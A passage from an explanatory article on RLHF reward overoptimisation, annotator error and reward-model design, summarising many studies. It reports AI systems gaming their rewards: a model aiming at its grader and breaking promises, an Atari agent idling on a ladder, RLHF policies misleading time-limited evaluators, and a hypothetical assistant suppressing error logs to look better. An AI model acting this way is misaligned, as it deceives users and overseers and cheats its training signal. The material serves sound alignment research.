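| Distance at which the gain is gone | twice the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

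Larger proxies made optimisation safer. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as proxies grew. Small changes in β matter a lot because β appears in an exponent. With invented numbers, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL of 7 to 20, and the gain there rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same distance.

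The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so a developer who uses the penalty still has to know roughly where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those it was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping. They inferred this after ruling out independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores, which makes optimisation less effective but does not make responses worse, as the covariance result also implies.

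### Error in fitting and error in the labels

The gap between a response's score and its true utility has two parts:

r − u = (r − v) + (v − u)

The first part, r − v, is fitting error, where the reward model mispredicts what people would choose, as with the garbled summary of the fridge post. The second part, v − u, is label error, where people choose something that is worse for them. The reward model may predict those choices perfectly. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the second part was zero by construction. They acknowledge this, and note that overoptimisation can also arise when annotators pick a response that only appears to match what they want, which their experiment leaves out.

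One of their examples shows the limits of the gold standard. They gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to choose among its answers. The best of 10 was a sponge, the correct answer, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, so it correctly counts as a failure. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, so it counts as an improvement on the sponge.

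A developer can find errors in fitting by having annotators label the new responses, and reduce them by adding those labels to the data, but this does not correct mistakes that annotators keep making. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model fitted to fresh labels each time, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances are additive.

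Lambert gives examples of overoptimisation that probably include both kinds. Some policies repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model raised the score, though annotators would reject such output at once. Others wrote long, confident responses that scored well without being more helpful, and annotators may have liked those.

### What later work on overoptimisation added

Later researchers have mostly kept using one model to stand in for people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. It reports that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation. This makes sense for fitting errors, which can differ between reward models, but reward models fitted to the same labels would all inherit any mistake in those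 labels.

The same problem occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same pattern of rising scores and falling quality in RLHF, direct preference optimisation and selection among finished responses.

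How far a developer can safely go depends on the number of labels, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy knows nothing about responses that appear in no comparison, so it can only gain by picking good ones from among those that do. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies no more than about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) when the KL divergence is at most K. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

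√(the smaller of log M and K)

Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula also gives developers a stopping rule, which is to let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. Aouad and colleagues have made the theory of fitting errors much more precise, but their result allows for labels with Bradley–Terry noise and not for labels that consistently favour the wrong response.

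### What annotators may have got wrong

The human experiments contain some evidence of errors in the labels. Stiennon and colleagues took such care over their annotators because, in an earlier project, annotators had favoured summaries that copied from the text, and the trained model copied heavily. The annotators thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because it would have predicted the annotators' preference for copying more closely.

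Instructions to annotators can also introduce errors. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that their instructions partly caused this kind of hedging.

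Even careful annotators could only judge a summary against the post. One young man posted about a girl he had taken out a few times, and his summary said that the feelings were obviously mutual and that they had taken things slowly because of exams. An annotator gave it 4 out of 7 for accuracy, presumably because the post did not say these things. Summaries by two trained policies, which had only the post to work from, got full marks. The poster may have been wrong about the girl's feelings, but he surely knew why they had taken things slowly.

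Nobody measured whether the summaries left readers better informed. A direct test would give people only the summary and ask them questions about the post. Annotators did something close to this when they wrote notes before seeing the post, but Stiennon and colleagues used the notes to aid judgement rather than to measure understanding. They also did not find out whether posters would have received better advice with a policy's summary than with their own, although many had posted to get advice.

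The same gap exists for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators to judge whether a response was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the response. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, some of whom were building products for other people. The researchers note that such a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform as long as possible, which the users may not want.

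The preference results are still good evidence that people were better off. A reader who wants the gist of a post benefits from a summary that covers more of it, and annotators who can read the post can judge coverage fairly well. Preferences are weaker evidence for advice, because much of its value depends on what happens later.

### Policies that aim at the grader

Training in these experiments favoured whatever scored well, and nothing suggests that the policies represented the process that scored them. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models try to satisfy the grader, meaning whatever process scores their outputs. The researchers, from OpenAI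 and the evaluation company Apollo Research, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run.

A policy that does what its developers want and a policy that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree. To create a conflict, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

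The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had said that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, the documents attributed one habit to the grader and another to users or developers. The model became more likely to choose the grader's habit as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. When the documents contrasted users with developers and left out the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. Training had apparently made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more responsive to anything it had read.

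This is only indirect evidence about preference labels, because the run was designed to improve capabilities, it included no safety training, and the documents described an automated grader that rewards completed tasks. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments but not in ordinary conversation. But if a chatbot did come to aim at approval in this way, it could work out in advance which wrong answers an annotator would accept, instead of finding them by trial and error. New labels would then reward it for predicting the annotator's mistakes correctly.

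## Montezuma's Revenge and the agent that stopped on a ladder

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key needed to finish the level. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent trained on this game with a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

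Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported the experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Van Roy (2025) attributes it to Christiano and colleagues in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, but the seven Atari games Christiano's team used did not include Montezuma's Revenge.

The ladder is useful only as a way to the key. Someone who prefers clips in which the character climbs towards the key is judging sensibly, and a reward model could predict those choices perfectly. Even with no error in the labels or the fit, the agent can stop on the ladder, because people choose a clip for where the character is heading, and training then rewards the agent for being on the ladder.

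### How progress turns into reward

To apply the Bradley–Terry formula to clips, Christiano and colleagues gave each moment of the game its own score and added the scores up:

P(clip 1 chosen over clip 2) = σ(sum of r over clip 1 − sum of r over clip 2)

Researchers call this sum the partial return because a clip shows only part of a game. The formula assumes that people compare the rewards collected during the clips and ignore what would happen next.

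Suppose the character climbs to the top of the ladder in one clip and wanders away from it in the other. Neither clip reaches the key, so the true reward is zero in both and the formula predicts an even split. If 88% of people choose the climb, the formula fits their choices only if the scores in that clip add up to 2 more than the scores in the other. The reward model therefore gives the upper rungs a positive score, and the agent collects that score at every step it spends there.

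Reward models can make this mistake even if nobody rewards progress. In most of their runs, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the annotators with a program that chose whichever clip gained more points, and the ladder behaviour probably comes from one of these runs. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Only the clip's total score affects the fit, so if the character takes the key at the last step, the reward model may also credit the steps just before it. Christiano and colleagues had noticed that reward models for simulated robots similarly gave high scores to behaviour that usually preceded a high reward. They suggested that this was why some of these agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

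The runs with human annotators are more direct evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors still favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, so it got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did clearly worse with human labels than with the program's, though partly for other reasons. Annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game score, so the agent became passive.

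Fresh labels can help correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. If labelling continues, someone will eventually compare a clip of the character standing on the ladder with one of it taking the key, and the reward model must then give the 25 steps of standing a lower total score. But the contractors were labelling throughout training, and their preference for exploration still trapped the agent.

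### Three states and a 2% error

One might expect credit for progress to do little harm, since it should lead the agent along the path a person would take. Marklund and colleagues show that this is false in general, using an example with three states:

| State | Reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
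| Instrumental goal (the ladder) | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal (the key) | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The person wants the highest average reward per step. Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It collects a total reward of 99 in 102 steps, an average of 0.97. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst possible result.

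The value of a state, V, is the total reward that an agent acting optimally can expect from that state onward, minus the best average reward for each step. V is set to 0 in the common state. From the instrumental goal, the agent collects 99 over the two steps it takes to return to the common state. Two average steps would bring 1.94, so V is 97.06. At the terminal goal, the agent collects 100 in one step, so V is 100 − 0.97, or 99.03. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is close to the highest.

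On the definition of Marklund and colleagues, a reward model conflates reward with value if its scores, up to a change of scale and a constant, equal

(1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is now the true reward and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. In the example, the instrumental goal gets a score of −1 + 98.06β. The agent then chooses between cycling through all three states and staying at the instrumental goal:

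| β | Score of the instrumental goal | Average score from cycling | Average score from staying | Average true reward of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1.00 |

The policy that maximises the score changes from the best to the worst when β is just over 2%. Even at 3%, the terminal goal scores about fifty times as high as the instrumental goal, so a developer who inspected the scores might not notice much wrong. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation can cause this, no matter how small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average score earns −1.

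The result depends on a large reward that the agent can collect only rarely. If the trip back to the instrumental goal took two steps on average instead of 100, β would have to exceed 58% before the agent got stuck. If the trip stayed long but the reward for the terminal goal were only 3, β would have to exceed 35%. The agent must also be able to stay at the instrumental goal. Montezuma's Revenge fits this description, since the agent can't finish the same level repeatedly but can stand on the top rung indefinitely.

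Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning produces conflation. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and choose according to the value of the state each step leads to, then with unlimited data the partial-return formula recovers V, so β is 1. At ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 then produces the worst policy. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. However, the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real reward models, and they do not estimate β for any of them.

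Their most realistic illustration is a hypothetical AI therapist. Therapists often treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. Professionals comparing transcripts would rightly favour one in which the patient manages the minute. If the AI therapist earned a score each time this happened, it could keep asking the patient to resist for one minute and never build up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and the scores would stop.

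### Better models of how people choose

The value of a state is a good guide to the next step. From the instrumental goal in the example, moving leads to a value of 99.03 and staying to 97.06, so an agent that chose the step with the higher value would move on. The agent gets stuck because training adds up the values of all the states the agent passes through. Several researchers have therefore proposed interpreting people's choices differently.

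Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. They measure this by regret, the total reward that the actions in the clip give up compared with the best available actions:

regret = sum over the clip of [V(state) − Q(state, action)]

Here Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally. The probability of choosing clip 1 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1). Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall and another scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't crashed yet, but the second has the lower regret. In the three-state example, every step spent waiting at the instrumental goal has a regret of 1.97, so an agent rewarded for low regret would not wait there.

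Knox and colleagues tested the idea on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid after learning what each event was worth in dollars. The regret model assigned people's actual answers a typical probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for partial return and 50% (0.69) for always predicting an even split. Regret was therefore better but still predicted individual choices poorly. Both models led to near-optimal policies with plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often with less.

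The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which someone wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that it can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right. This person therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A learning algorithm that models the grid's walls correctly, and treats the person as knowing about them, would infer that the person wants the robot to be on the left.

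Their alternative scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

sum of r over the clip + V(final state)

V now stands for what the person expects to happen after the clip, whether or not they are right. The developer fits both r and V to the person's choices, then trains the agent on r alone. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice depends only on r. Pairs that end in different states help to estimate V.

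Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method can recover a person's goals even when the person has false beliefs. They assume that some reward function represents what the person wants, and that the person prefers whichever clip they believe leads to the better future. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, because these assumptions specify how the person's choices relate to what they want.

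They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same goal from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 labels for a whole Atari game. Learning was faster when the two clips ended in the same place. The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumed. If people choose by regret and have false beliefs, the bootstrapped model can recover the wrong goal too.

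### What annotators expect the agent to do next

Someone who prefers the clip of the character at the top of the ladder presumably expects it to take the key next. That would be a reasonable prediction about a competent player, but it was wrong here because the agent had learned to stand still.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences depend on what people believe the agent can do. It replaces the optimal behaviour in the regret model with the behaviour the annotator imagines. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. An annotator who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but a trained car that drives imperfectly may go over the edge. An annotator who underestimates the car would choose the longer road unnecessarily.

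Dandekar and colleagues changed study participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities and found that the participants' preferences changed significantly. In simulations, policies usually did best when the annotator's beliefs were close to those that lead to the best policy training can actually produce. They also bound the loss from a wrong belief. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on rewards one step later. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100δ. It assumes that the annotator's choices are noiseless and that the policy is consistent with all of them.

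Developers could instead teach annotators to choose as their formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this:

- They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip. People's choices then followed the intended model closely, but a developer would need to know the true reward already.
- They trained people to judge clips by one model or the other. This also worked well, but when people had to apply the training to a new task, their choices did not fit one of the two models at all. The researchers suspect that the exercise was too tiring.
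- They changed only the wording of the question. This had a significant effect for some models in some settings.

Teaching people to judge clips by partial return would stop them from giving credit for progress, but it would also remove any information about later consequences from their labels. Those consequences are often most of what matters in advice. An annotator who ignored everything after the traveller's chat would have no reason to prefer the warning about the connecting flight.

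### Single answers and longer conversations

The ladder problem applies only weakly to chatbots trained on single answers because, as Knox and colleagues note, developers usually treat a whole response as one step. The policy collects one score and the episode ends, so it can't gain by lingering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise say that single-step training effectively removes the differences between the models of choice. If annotators choose the warning because it would get the traveller to the wedding, its score includes a forecast of that benefit, and raising the score is the right aim as long as the forecast is correct. People may still forecast badly, and the AI may distort their expectations, but a better formula for adding up rewards would not fix either problem.

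The problem can return if developers add up scores over a conversation. Suppose the traveller asks the chatbot to book a later flight. Each turn that seems to bring the booking closer scores 3, and the booking scores 10 and ends the conversation. Four extra rounds of comparing flights would score 12, more than the booking, and the chatbot could still make the booking afterwards. The traveller might approve of every round and still wait far too long for a ticket. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were not aware that this kind of training widely used multi-turn interactions, but they expect the choice of model to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks.

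## Evaluators with only minutes to check an answer

In the ladder example, people judged the clips sensibly, and the problem came from how their judgements were used in training. With long or technical answers, the judgements themselves may be wrong, because annotators often can't check everything in the time they have. Christiano's contractors could compare two video clips in a few seconds, but checking a program, or an argument about a long text, can take many minutes.

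### Approval rose but accuracy did not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, though the passage takes about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

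For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human labels for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

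| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

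The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

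### How much of this was the training setup

Other researchers have since found serious flaws in the reading experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut each passage to about a tenth of its length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward answers for how they sounded.

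Chandna and his co-authors repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both the reward model and the policy the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text.

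Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that popular training software often truncates texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long source in the time available. The second point fairly describes some evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage too. In terms of the covariance result, the policy had almost no way to vary true utility, so Var(u) was close to zero and the policy could raise its score only by being more convincing. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what optimisation does when the policy can't give better answers, but poor evidence of how often that happens in practice.

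Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether wrong answers also become more convincing when the policy can read the passage. If they do, to the same extent as before, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% (47% of the 51% that were wrong) to 20% (70% of 28%). Users would be slightly better off overall but would find each mistake harder to catch.

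This criticism applies less to the programming result. Only about a third of the problem descriptions were truncated in training, though program length was also limited, and the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Other work partly supports the concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised both evaluators' ratings and the amount of misleading language. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", so annotators also miss errors in data for real products.

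### When part of the work is out of sight

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let u(s) be the true utility of a course of events s. The evaluator sees an observation o(s) and has a belief B about which events could have produced it. Perceived utility is the average true utility under that belief:

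v(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · u(s′)

With unlimited labels, standard RLHF recovers v up to a constant. The policy it favours is therefore the one whose visible results look best.

The gap between v and u consists of overestimation, where v is higher, and underestimation, where u is higher. For any policy,

average v − average u = average overestimation − average underestimation

Unless one policy is best on both measures, the policy with the highest average v has a lower average u than the policy with the highest average u. Its average v is higher, so the left-hand side is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues have a term for each change, though neither term implies that the policy intends anything. "Deceptive inflation" is a rise in overestimation that makes a policy look better, and "overjustification" is a fall in underestimation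 that sacrifices true utility.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time, success is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. A failure is worth −2 if the log shows the error, but −6 if the assistant suppresses the message, because the user then doesn't know that anything is broken. An evaluator who finds no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing.

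| What the assistant does | Average perceived utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Does nothing | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Training on this evaluator's labels favours suppressing errors, although showing them is twice as good for the user. Showing errors would score higher if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than one in three.

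Suspicion has a drawback too, because it encourages overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning with the adviser. Reporting for the full hour would leave the adviser better informed but leave no time to plan.

If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. In four small simulated tests, this produced the best policy three times and standard RLHF never did, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Whatever the method, some information is missing from the labels. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error, so the labels cannot show how much the evaluator would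 mind the suppression.

Annotators may also judge a response without reading all of it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked annotators' reading through their mouse movements, found that they were less likely to finish reading responses they later rejected.

### When the difference is visible but easy to miss

Even an annotator with everything on the screen may not notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

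log odds of choosing A over B = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better A is by the annotator's own standards after full consideration. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 measures how much that difference affects the choice. The default η covers everything that sways the choice regardless of Δ, such as a habit of picking the first response or the more fluent one.

The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gain from choosing well but lose κ units of utility for each unit of information they take in. The best strategy is a logit rule in which β is 1/κ and η reflects what the person would tend to choose before looking. Xing uses this theory as motivation and does not derive the whole model from it.

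Suppose the traveller with the tight connection would, after full consideration, rate the warning 3 points above the cheerful yes. With β = 1 and no default, 95% of such travellers would choose the warning. With β = 0.1, only 57% would. If the cheerful tone also adds a default of 0.5 in favour of the yes, the figure falls to 45%, and most travellers choose the worse response. A nearly even split can mean that a large difference in quality is hard to see, but a standard reward model treats a 57% majority as a small difference.

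Varying attention can leave developers with labels that no single score can fit. If every response has a score, the log odds are differences between scores, and these cancel around any cycle:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Xing proves that a score can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Labels meet this condition when there are no defaults and annotators pay equal attention to every pair, because attention then only rescales the scores. They generally fail it when attention varies. Labels can also meet the condition and still be inaccurate, for example if annotators have the same bias towards confident prose in every comparison.

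In Xing's example, three responses have considered values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no defaults:

| Comparison | Considered difference | Attention β | Log odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

In each pair, most annotators choose the better response. But going from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the closest Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B now ranks above A because annotators notice B's advantage over C much more easily than A's advantage over C. If A and B were equally likely before training, a policy trained at t = 5 would produce B nearly twice as often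 as A.

The right order cannot be recovered from choices alone, even with more labels or a better statistical model. A 60% majority for A over B has log odds of 0.4. This could mean that A is better by 0.4 and attention (β) is 1, or that A is better by 4 and β is 0.1. It could also mean that A is worse by 1, β is 1 and a default of 1.4 favours A. Xing proves that if defaults are free to vary, any set of values, with any levels of attention, can fit any choice probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same for wants and biases in general.

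Low attention also makes labels less informative when there are no defaults and the developer knows β. If two responses differ by 1 point, any method needs at least 4 labels to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error when β is 1, and at least 325 when β is 0.1. Reward models are usually fitted to one label per pair.

Xing tested for cycles in 15,001 real Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 models. The part that no score could fit made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average (p = 0.008). This counts against a single score for the pooled votes, but the misfit is small. Inattention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many prompts and users, and pooling people with different tastes can also create cycles.

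### Annotators who contradict themselves

If annotators often answer without a settled view, they should sometimes contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two data sets for cases where one person had scored the same or a similar item twice on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

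In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were inconsistent. The 36% figure overstates the error, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. For the three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the pairs of ratings were more than 15 points apart.

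Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish preferences that people construct on the spot from "non-attitudes", where people have no preference but answer anyway. They classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM items as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Non-attitudes about greetings probably matter little for welfare, since nobody is much better off with one greeting than another. Constructed preferences can still contain information, since someone who picks the same answer in three contexts out of four may have a real but weak preference for it.

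Random inconsistency would average out over many annotators, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent annotators are also not necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

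Choices between two responses are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose weak judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between paired responses and justify their choices, but sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps. They saw only one response at that point and may have forgotten which it was, so this does not prove that their choices were arbitrary. Developers may not notice bad labels either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a data set at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage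 points.

### Time, repetition and assistance

More time helps when annotators have access to the evidence. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But careful labelling is slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a difficult request. At that rate, the 64,832 comparisons in Stiennon's summarisation project would have taken about 7,500 hours. In the 2025 study, annotators who had already read the responses needed only 9% more time to mark the parts they liked and disliked, and these marks give a developer much more information about the reasons for a choice.

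More time would not help an evaluator who is reading a log with the errors removed. That evaluator needs the full record. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones.

Response times might help developers decide which comparisons to recheck. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, while a single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. But an annotator who misses a hidden mistake may also answer quickly, so a fast response does not always mean the comparison was easy.

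Asking the same person a question again measures how stable their answer is, and asking several people can cancel out individual errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%.

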